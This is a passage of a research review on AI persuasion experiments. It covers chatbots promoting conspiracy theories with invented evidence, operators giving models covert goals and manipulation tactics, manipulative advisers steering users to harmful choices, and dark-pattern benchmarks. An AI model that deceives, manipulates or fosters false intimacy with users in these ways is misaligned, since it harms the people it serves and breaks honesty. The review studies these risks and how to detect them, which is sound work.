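| 2: ordinary GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3: ordinary GPT-4o told to be accurate (818 people) | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two studies, promoting and debunking worked about equally well, with differences within the margin of error. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

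Unlike most experiments on AI persuasion, these had no control group, so the figures are changes from before to after. The researchers left it out because people in earlier control groups had hardly changed their beliefs. A general drift in the ratings could not explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions, but it could make one effect look slightly bigger and the other slightly smaller. The evidence that AI can promote false theories is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so just as effectively as it debunks them.

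Promotion led many people to think the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely, a difference the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in Study 4.

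People liked the misleading chatbot better than the debunking one. In Study 1, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with a theory they already half believed. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked to the misleading chatbot, and by 0.37 among those who talked to the debunking one. A company or campaign that misled people in this way might not lose their trust, at least until people found out.

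### Correcting the false belief

Because it would have been unethical to leave people misinformed, the researchers showed everyone in the promoting group a notice that the AI might have used false information. Each person then talked with a second model, which was given the whole first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to almost six points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, also to below its starting level.

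This shows that the new beliefs were not hard to correct, but the conditions for correcting them were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a source with a full transcript, to people who had just acknowledged that they had probably heard false claims. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out, and perhaps nobody else has seen the conversation.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

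In Study 3, the researchers replaced the permission to invent evidence with a truth constraint, which instructed the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.6 points, a little over a third of its effect in Study 2. Debunking remained almost as effective, because the model had already been relying on true claims.

The constraint reduced the average increase in belief from 11.9 to 4.6 points in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory as instructed, but with weaker arguments. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the first effect, but their figures suggest a more even split. The averages imply that the conversations in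 which the model complied raised belief by nearly 8 points. By that rough calculation, non-compliance explains a little under half of the drop, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

The size of the drop is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers recruited participants separately for each study, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average than those in Study 2. They also did not preregister Study 3. But within that study they randomly assigned participants to promotion or debunking, so the evidence for debunking's advantage under the constraint is solid.

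Promotion still had some effect because a model can mislead with true statements. It can pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two unrelated events side by side. This is called paltering, and it is common in human-written conspiracy theories.

The more serious limitation is that the truth constraint was a line in the system prompt, which the operator writes. An operator who wants to spread a falsehood can leave that line out, or give the model permission to lie, as the researchers did in their other studies. To stop such an operator, the developer would have to build the constraint into the model itself. Even then, outsiders who can train the model further might remove it, the way the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards for Study 1.

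### Refusal by GPT-5.2

Study 4 showed that a developer can build in something like this constraint. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models, all with their normal safeguards and all with permission to invent evidence. These are the results when the instruction was to promote the theory:

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which the model complied | False claims |
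|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. People believed the theory less after talking with it, even though its instructions were to convince them. The other three models were more effective at promotion than GPT-4o had been, so newer models are not automatically safer in this respect. Of these three, Claude raised belief the most and made the fewest false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but making more false claims evidently didn't guarantee more persuasion.

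OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.2 do not bind its later models, and there seems to be no published test of whether those models refuse as well. The closest recent studies test whether a user can persuade a model to agree with a falsehood. In one, all 15 models eventually gave up correct answers about the climate when users kept objecting, according to International Business Times UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes another in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Neither result shows whether these models would obey an operator who ordered them to mislead the public.

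### What people would say in public

Debunking had a much clearer advantage over promotion in its effect on sharing. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. After promotion, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant, and there was no reliable change with Gemini.

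Refusals by GPT-5.2 exaggerate the overall gap, but debunking still shifted posts about three times as much when the researchers counted only conversations where the model complied. The difference also appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved the way the AI argued. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a false belief that comes from a chatbot may spread less than the change in belief suggests. The posts were hypothetical, though, and a person can act on a belief without posting about it.

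### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

AI models can make false claims without being told to lie. In their 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.

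The trade-off was steepest in the conditions designed for maximum persuasion. In those conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also more than three times as many true claims.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

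Falsehoods added nothing here, whereas the truth constraint greatly weakened the case for conspiracy theories. The subject matter probably explains the difference. Plenty of true facts support either side of a debate about taxes or housing, so false claims add little, but few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

### Rules that leave the judgement to users

People are poor at noticing when claims are false. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up", and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The question is an imperfect measure, since a listener might think that a claim is wrong without suspecting a lie. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was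 associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, people also rated the promoting chatbot about as unbiased as the debunking one, although the promoting chatbot's share of false claims was more than twice as high.

Persuasion with false claims is a problem for any rule that relies only on telling people they are talking to a machine or warning them that it may be wrong. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the information might not be accurate. The chatbot still raised their belief in the theory by 13.6 points in Study 1. Everyone saw the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it made the increase smaller, but it clearly did not prevent the increase.

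Users also cannot check claims as fast as a chatbot makes them. A specific rebuttal did work, but someone other than the user had to prepare it. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on the people who build and deploy the AI. This supports placing duties on developers and operators.

A duty to make only true claims would not prevent all misleading persuasion. Costello and colleagues separately analysed the quarter of conversations in each study with the most accurate claims. In Study 2, promotion raised belief by 11.5 points in those conversations, almost exactly as much as on average. A regulator who checked each sentence would find little wrong with many of these conversations, and would have to judge whether the selection of facts was misleading as a whole.

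## From changed opinions to action

Almost all the effects described so far are changes in questionnaire ratings, but campaigns, charities and shops care about what people do. Suppose one woman rates a petition to protect trees at 90 out of 100 but has never got round to signing it, and her neighbour rates it at 20. A chatbot could raise the neighbour's rating to 45 without gaining a signature. It could also get the first woman to open the petition's website and sign, even though her opinion stays the same.

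People who are not yet convinced need reasons, while those who already agree need a prompt or a plan to act. Experiments suggest that AI can supply both, but that it needs different instructions to be most effective at changing actions than at changing opinions.

### Real petitions

The main evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. About four-fifths then talked for around seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign. The rest chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

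Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign. They had to fill in their full name and email address, consent to emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The first experiment also tested other actions:

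- Participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked about the petition gave a share of it to the organisation that was 4.9 percentage points larger, or about 8p more.
- They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when they could switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.
- They could raise 3p per click by clicking the screen up to 100 times, and they made 2.3 more clicks. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

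The units differ, but the effects look smaller where the action took money or effort.

People in the control group rated the petition and had the same chance to sign it, but had no conversation about it first. Neither experiment had a group that received only a reminder or a polite request, so the effects include whatever those alone would have achieved. The researchers reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that AI's effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. The comparison is loose because those experiments varied a lot.

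### More persuaded, but no more likely to sign

The conditions that raised support for the petition most did not clearly produce the most signatures. They should have done so if people signed because the AI had changed their minds. Across the first experiment's 15 conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the second experiment's eight conditions it was 0.18, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

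These correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The correlations also compare conditions rather than people, so a participant whose opinion rose may still have been more likely to sign than one whose opinion stayed the same.

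The results on information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive prompts. But the two approaches raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, the same instruction ranked first of the eight on attitudes and last on signing.

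Participants' own reports are consistent with this. Opinions changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and not significant. Claim density may help explain how AI changes opinions, but this evidence does not suggest that it explains how AI gets people to act.

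### Eight ways to ask for a signature

To find out what does move people to act, the researchers gave the models in the second experiment one of eight strategies from research on persuasion:

- Emotional activation: the model used vivid descriptions of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage.
- Implementation intentions: it helped the person make a concrete plan for when, where and how to sign.
- Identity labelling: it described the person as someone who acts on their values, so that signing would fit their picture of themselves.
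- Commitment escalation: it asked for agreement in small steps, from a shared value to an intention and then a pledge.
- Anticipated regret: it asked the person to imagine how they would feel later if they did nothing.
- Issue information: it gave facts and expert findings about the problem.
- Impact information: it gave evidence of what one person's action can achieve.
- All combined: it received descriptions of the other seven and chose which to use, if any.

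All eight strategies increased petition signing. The combined strategy raised it by 23.7 percentage points, implementation intentions by 21.2 and commitment escalation by 20.6. Issue information had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points. The effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no significant effect on it.

The choice of strategy strongly affected opinions but had little effect on whether people signed the petition. Every model was instructed to get the petition signed, and that shared instruction may account for most of the effect on signatures. The researchers suspect that the main difficulty in using AI this way is getting people into the conversation, rather than choosing the right technique.

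Prompting people to make plans or pledges, giving them flattering labels and asking them to imagine regret all require few factual claims. A duty to be accurate would therefore do little to restrain a chatbot that relied on these techniques.

### Mobilising people who already agree

The researchers also found that the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not strongly supported the petition at the start, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who had. Political scientists draw a similar distinction between persuading people and mobilising existing supporters.

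This would explain why issue information was least effective at getting people to sign. Someone who already wants to protect trees gains little from another reason to do so, but may respond to a specific request. Supporters' ratings also had less room to rise, but the researchers checked and found that this did not account for the difference.

The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory, and the choice of causes may have favoured mobilising supporters over changing minds. Petitions to protect trees or help disabled children probably start with many sympathisers. A chatbot would have fewer supporters to mobilise for a petition that most people opposed, so changing minds might matter more in that case.

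### Raising money against professionals

In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could raise more money than professional canvassers. The 18 canvassers worked for the same firm, AppcoUK, and for the same pay and prizes as those in the opinion experiments. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation to the charity would achieve. After a typed conversation with a median length of ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

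Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person. Talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 points. More people gave something after talking to the AI, by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors gave about 13p more on average than the canvassers' donors.

On these figures the AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The gap of 14.7 points is much better established, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

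The experiment does not show why the AI did better. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies from the petition experiments, including several it had not been instructed to use. The largest gap was in helping them form a concrete plan. But such uniformly high ratings may only mean that people felt convinced. The researchers also did not slow the AI down, as they had in the debating experiments, so it is unclear whether its advantage with donations depends on writing more and faster. The effect was also brief, with no detectable difference in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

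### Advice without an instruction to persuade

The AI in these experiments had a goal, and an AI without one may be very convincing but still leave behaviour unchanged. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked about 420 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Anyone who won had the prize split as they had chosen. Before deciding, some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody.

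People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out a difference of several pounds.

The AI adapted its advice to the user. When asked directly how to divide the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations with users, it did not always suggest a donation, but when it did, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

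An assistant that favours the same choices with everyone may have more effect. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital and randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Offering the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

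Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on actual users was probably several times larger. The researchers attribute the slant to developers' caution about legal liability. If they are right, one company's caution changed what doctors prescribed, although nobody had set out to persuade the patients.

### Vaccines, purchases and pensions

The best evidence on health behaviour comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). HPV is a virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. The trial covered 2,671 parents of girls in 180 Chinese school classes. Researchers gave parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes access to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on information checked by health experts. Parents could choose whether to use it, and those who did typically logged in once.

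After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked a vaccination for their daughter or had her vaccinated, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Unlike signing a petition, vaccination cost families $48 to $183 a dose. About half of the chatbot group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the control group.

Yet the chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. Hou and colleagues suggest that two weeks was too short to change deep-seated attitudes. The chatbot may also have prompted parents who were already willing to act, since more than 70% were willing at the start but few had acted.

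The evidence is limited because most of the 7.1% were bookings that parents reported themselves, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one in the control group. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a reminder every four days, and the reminders alone may have prompted some of the bookings.

A larger experiment found similar results in shopping. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment on an international retail platform with 44,614 customers who had contacted customer service before buying. Some got a chatbot that answered their questions, and the others got an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%.

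Across the platform's experiments, such gains came mainly from more people buying, not from larger orders, and customers did not return more products or leave worse ratings. These customers were already interested enough to ask a question, and without the chatbot they would have received no answer. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they could not tell how much the chatbot persuaded people and how much it simply told them what they needed to know.

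AI may have more influence over which option people choose than over how much they want it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that a chatbot could steer people towards particular books, but did not make them significantly more likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

People also follow financial advice only partly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Koreans with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into their final choices. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

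### How far the results reach

The petition and donation experiments paid people to take part, and the actions measured required little of them. Signing meant giving a few details and receiving some future emails, and the money for Save the Children came from a bonus participants had only just received. A 21p donation is not evidence that a chatbot could get someone to hand over their savings. The vaccine trial shows that the effects extend beyond trivial acts, but its chatbot helped parents do something most of them already favoured.

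Participants also gave the AI their attention throughout the conversation because that was the task. In ordinary use, a persuasive conversation may never start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that eight weeks of covert persuasion by an everyday assistant moved opinions only about a tenth as far as a single assigned conversation did.

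### Testing models on action as well as opinion

Large tests of AI persuasion have mostly measured opinions. The UK government's AI Security Institute carried out a 2025 *Science* study with several universities, and the institute's *How do AI models persuade?* presents the study as research into how AI can shape political attitudes. A regulator who relied only on such tests could make several mistakes.

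A tester who wants to know the most a model can do will use the prompt that persuades best. If the tester chose the prompt by its effect on attitudes, it would be the one telling the model to give facts about the issue. In the petition experiments, that prompt raised signatures by 16.2 points, while another raised them by 23.7, so the tester would have underestimated the model's effect on behaviour by about a third.

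A model could also pass the test while changing what people do. If Hou and colleagues had asked only about willingness and confidence, they would have concluded that their chatbot did not work. People who already agree are the most at risk of being mobilised, but their ratings hardly move. A test that recruits only opponents and undecided people would miss them.

Attitude tests are still useful when the concern is belief itself, as with conspiracy theories, and the correlations in the petition experiments are too imprecise to show that opinion and action are unrelated. But a regulator concerned with behaviour should measure at least one real action and report the results for supporters and opponents separately. Including a group that receives only a plain request would show how much the conversation adds. It would also help to test actions that demand more of people, as well as less, because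 success with free petitions is weak evidence that a model could get people to do something they would hesitate to do.

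## Manipulative tactics in AI conversation

Some of the strategies that gathered petition signatures, such as asking people to imagine their regret, come close to manipulation, but the researchers did not count how often the models manipulated people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted this in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They found that how often a model manipulates poorly predicts how many people it sways.

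The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and the subject was public policy, finance or health. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. Another third talked to the model under explicit steering, in which the system prompt gave it a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. The rest talked to it under non-explicit steering, in which the prompt also gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

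Participants could then act on their views:

- Policy: after considering a proposal such as live facial recognition for the police, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- Finance: they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
- Health: they chose between two supplements, then could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of a bonus for a few days' supply.

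The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, and participants learned about the deception afterwards.

### Eight tactics and how often they appeared

The researchers consulted outside experts and settled on eight tactics to count:

- Appeals to fear: exaggerating a real danger or inventing one.
- Appeals to guilt: making someone feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting.
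- Othering and maligning: attributing bad qualities to another group or unfairly blaming it.
- Doubt in the environment: undermining trust in other people, the news media or institutions.
- Doubt in perception: making someone question their own memory, abilities or judgement.
- False promises: offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- Social conformity pressure: pushing someone to follow the norms of a group.
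- False urgency or scarcity: rushing a decision by stressing a deadline or short supply.

No such list is complete. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which appeals to authority, which are not among the eight listed, had the strongest effect and lasted the longest.

The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common. The lower figure is more relevant to ordinary products. If a company gave the model a goal and forbade it to deceive, about one in eleven replies would still be manipulative at that rate.

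Both percentages depend on the judgments of a language model, which was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. People struggled with the difficult examples too. Experts' agreement with the model was 0.15 and their agreement with laypeople was −0.05, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably more reliable than either figure, since the same model scored both groups.

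When the researchers had a language model play the participant, the share of manipulative replies rose to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, probably because simulated people converse differently from real ones. The share was 1.9% when the researchers only asked the model to help the simulated person decide. Most of the manipulation therefore seems to come from giving the model a goal, even without telling it to manipulate.

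### Effects on beliefs and actions

The table gives odds ratios comparing a conversation with the cards, so a figure above 1 means the conversation had a greater effect. An asterisk marks results within the margin of error.

| Outcome | Policy, explicit | Policy, non-explicit | Finance, explicit | Finance, non-explicit | Health, explicit | Health, non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | 1.04* | 0.73 |
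| Changed sides | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | 0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.20* | 1.16* | 1.07* | 1.05* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.16* | 1.02* |

The cards used for comparison explain much of the AI's large apparent advantage in finance over health, and part of King's finding that it was least effective on health. Under explicit steering, 49% of the people who could strengthen their view did so in finance and 59% did in health. The odds ratio is still much higher in finance because the cards there strengthened only 17% of readers' views, compared with 58% in health. The finance cards summarised analysts' opinions, while the health cards quoted fictional users of the supplements, which people may have found more convincing. Changes of side, however, were more common in finance (65%) than in health (55%).

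Gemini performed oddly in health, where under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

### More manipulation without more success

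In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies without significantly changing any of the four outcomes. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, about 49% changed sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering. The groups were too small to rule out an advantage of up to about nine percentage points for explicit steering, so the tactics may have had some effect, though they clearly did not triple the effect of steering.

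Explicit steering significantly outperformed non-explicit steering in three of the twelve comparisons across the three subjects. On finance and health, it strengthened more people's views, and on health it also made more people change sides. Telling a model to manipulate can evidently make it more persuasive in some settings, perhaps most where it otherwise persuades badly. But the researchers did not count manipulative tactics in the finance and health conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics made the difference.

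People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position or act on it. Othering and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more changes in belief. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, after the team found an error in how it had filtered the data. They are also exploratory, since the researchers tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests. The results don't show that guilt puts people off, because a model may use guilt when the person is already refusing.

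Counting manipulative tactics is a reasonable way to measure process harm but a poor way to measure outcome harm. A regulator who relied on such a count could approve a model that rarely uses fear or guilt but uses other means to talk people into poor decisions.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign up for something or give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants were more alike.

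The country comparisons combined all participants, including those who only read cards, so they may reflect general differences in how willing people are to donate or ask for advice. The policies and funds also differed between countries. The results therefore don't establish that Indians are easier for AI to manipulate, but they show that a test on British and American volunteers may not predict what happens elsewhere.

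### Advisers with a hidden goal

A model can steer people towards bad choices without being instructed in manipulative techniques. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider either financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees.

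Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the model:

- A neutral agent tried to help the user.
- A manipulative agent scored 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one.
- A strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and also a list of established manipulation techniques.

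| Agent | Shifted to a harmful option, financial | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Strategy-enhanced | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The list of techniques made no clear difference, so anyone who can write a hidden goal into a system prompt could apparently get most of the effect without knowing any psychology.

These gaps are about as large as DeepMind's in finance and larger than those in policy and health. But they measure something different, because Sabour and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice. In the financial scenarios, the neutral agent moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative agents. The gap therefore includes the help people would have received from the neutral agent.

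The strategy-enhanced agent was mostly pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, it used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 46% of its replies and guilt trips in only 5%. A judge looking for DeepMind's eight tactics might have missed much of this. Most users missed it too, since 76% to 87% of those who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful. Users were more often suspicious in the financial scenarios, where 29% of those who talked to the strategy-enhanced agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted.

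The choices were hypothetical, and the products had no brand names that might have made people more cautious. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides a stricter test. Participants chose between two index funds with different fees and earned money based on their decisions. For any given amount invested, one fund paid out less than the other however the market moved, so choosing it was clearly a mistake.

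When a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted the better of two funds, the share of people who chose that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people who had no advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one was 29.3 points lower than with no advice. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's own, with a disclosed interest in the decision, did not detectably weaken its influence. The chatbot was also more effective than human lay advisers who earned a commission, reducing the share who chose the better fund by 13.6 points more than they did when both promoted the worse one.

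The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, such as comparisons of the funds' fees. Bad financial advice often works this way outside experiments too. The adviser misleads clients by emphasising some fees over others, so a reviewer looking for fear, guilt or false urgency would probably find little to object to.

### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing detectors could read a conversation and flag a user who was being misled. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or beneficial. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

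A harmful hidden incentive doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief. The researchers also applied nine detectors from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion, but the scores barely correlated with how much people changed their minds. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, and the ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a correlation of 0.14.

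This test may have made the detectors look worse than they are, because it measured the size of the change in either direction. A person who recoiled from a manipulative reply counted the same as one who gave in. The detectors were also designed for a different purpose, recognising manipulative language. Even so, anyone using them to find the most affected users would do little better than picking at random.

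Shen and colleagues then gave each conversation and the user's first rating to four language models and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the detectors achieved. Adding the user's age, personality and other details did not consistently improve the predictions.

In absolute terms, though, the predictions were poor. Participants' ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been wrong by that amount. Without the personal details, GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points on average and Llama 3.1 by 16.6. Such predictions might help a company choose which conversations to review, but they are too inaccurate to show that a particular user has been misled.

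### Benchmarks without people

Experiments with thousands of volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases that they can run on any model. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested for dark patterns, a term for design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. They gave 660 prompts to each of 14 models and had three of the same models judge all the replies. The prompts covered six behaviours:

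| Behaviour | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention: fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation: producing dangerous or misleading content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation: implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias: favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
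| Sycophancy: reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly | 13% |

Dark patterns appeared in 48% of conversations on average, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so ordinary users would encounter them less often. The models tested are also long out of date. Harmful generation is a different kind of problem, since a model that writes propaganda on request is not manipulating the person who asked for it.

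DarkBench is useful for comparing models under identical conditions. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates of manipulative tactics, which suggests that developers' choices matter. But DarkBench tests only a single reply to each prompt, from a model without the system prompt it would have in a real product. It cannot detect tactics that emerge during a longer exchange, such as a companion app trying to keep users talking after they say goodbye.

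*CogManip* (2026) uses longer conversations and covers 1,000 scenarios, 15 manipulation strategies and 13 newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek v3.2 had the highest manipulation scores. All four rank well for general ability, and the researchers suggest more capable models may pose a greater risk. The evidence for that is weak, because GPT-5.4 ranked second for general ability but was not among the four.

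A single manipulation score may not mean much, because a model's behaviour can vary with the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. In the sales task, the model played a seller answering five factual questions, and a program compared its answers with the product's true specification. In the bargaining task, the model could get a bigger share by overstating how much it valued the goods. Tasks like these let the researchers measure dishonesty without relying on a language model to judge what counts as manipulation.

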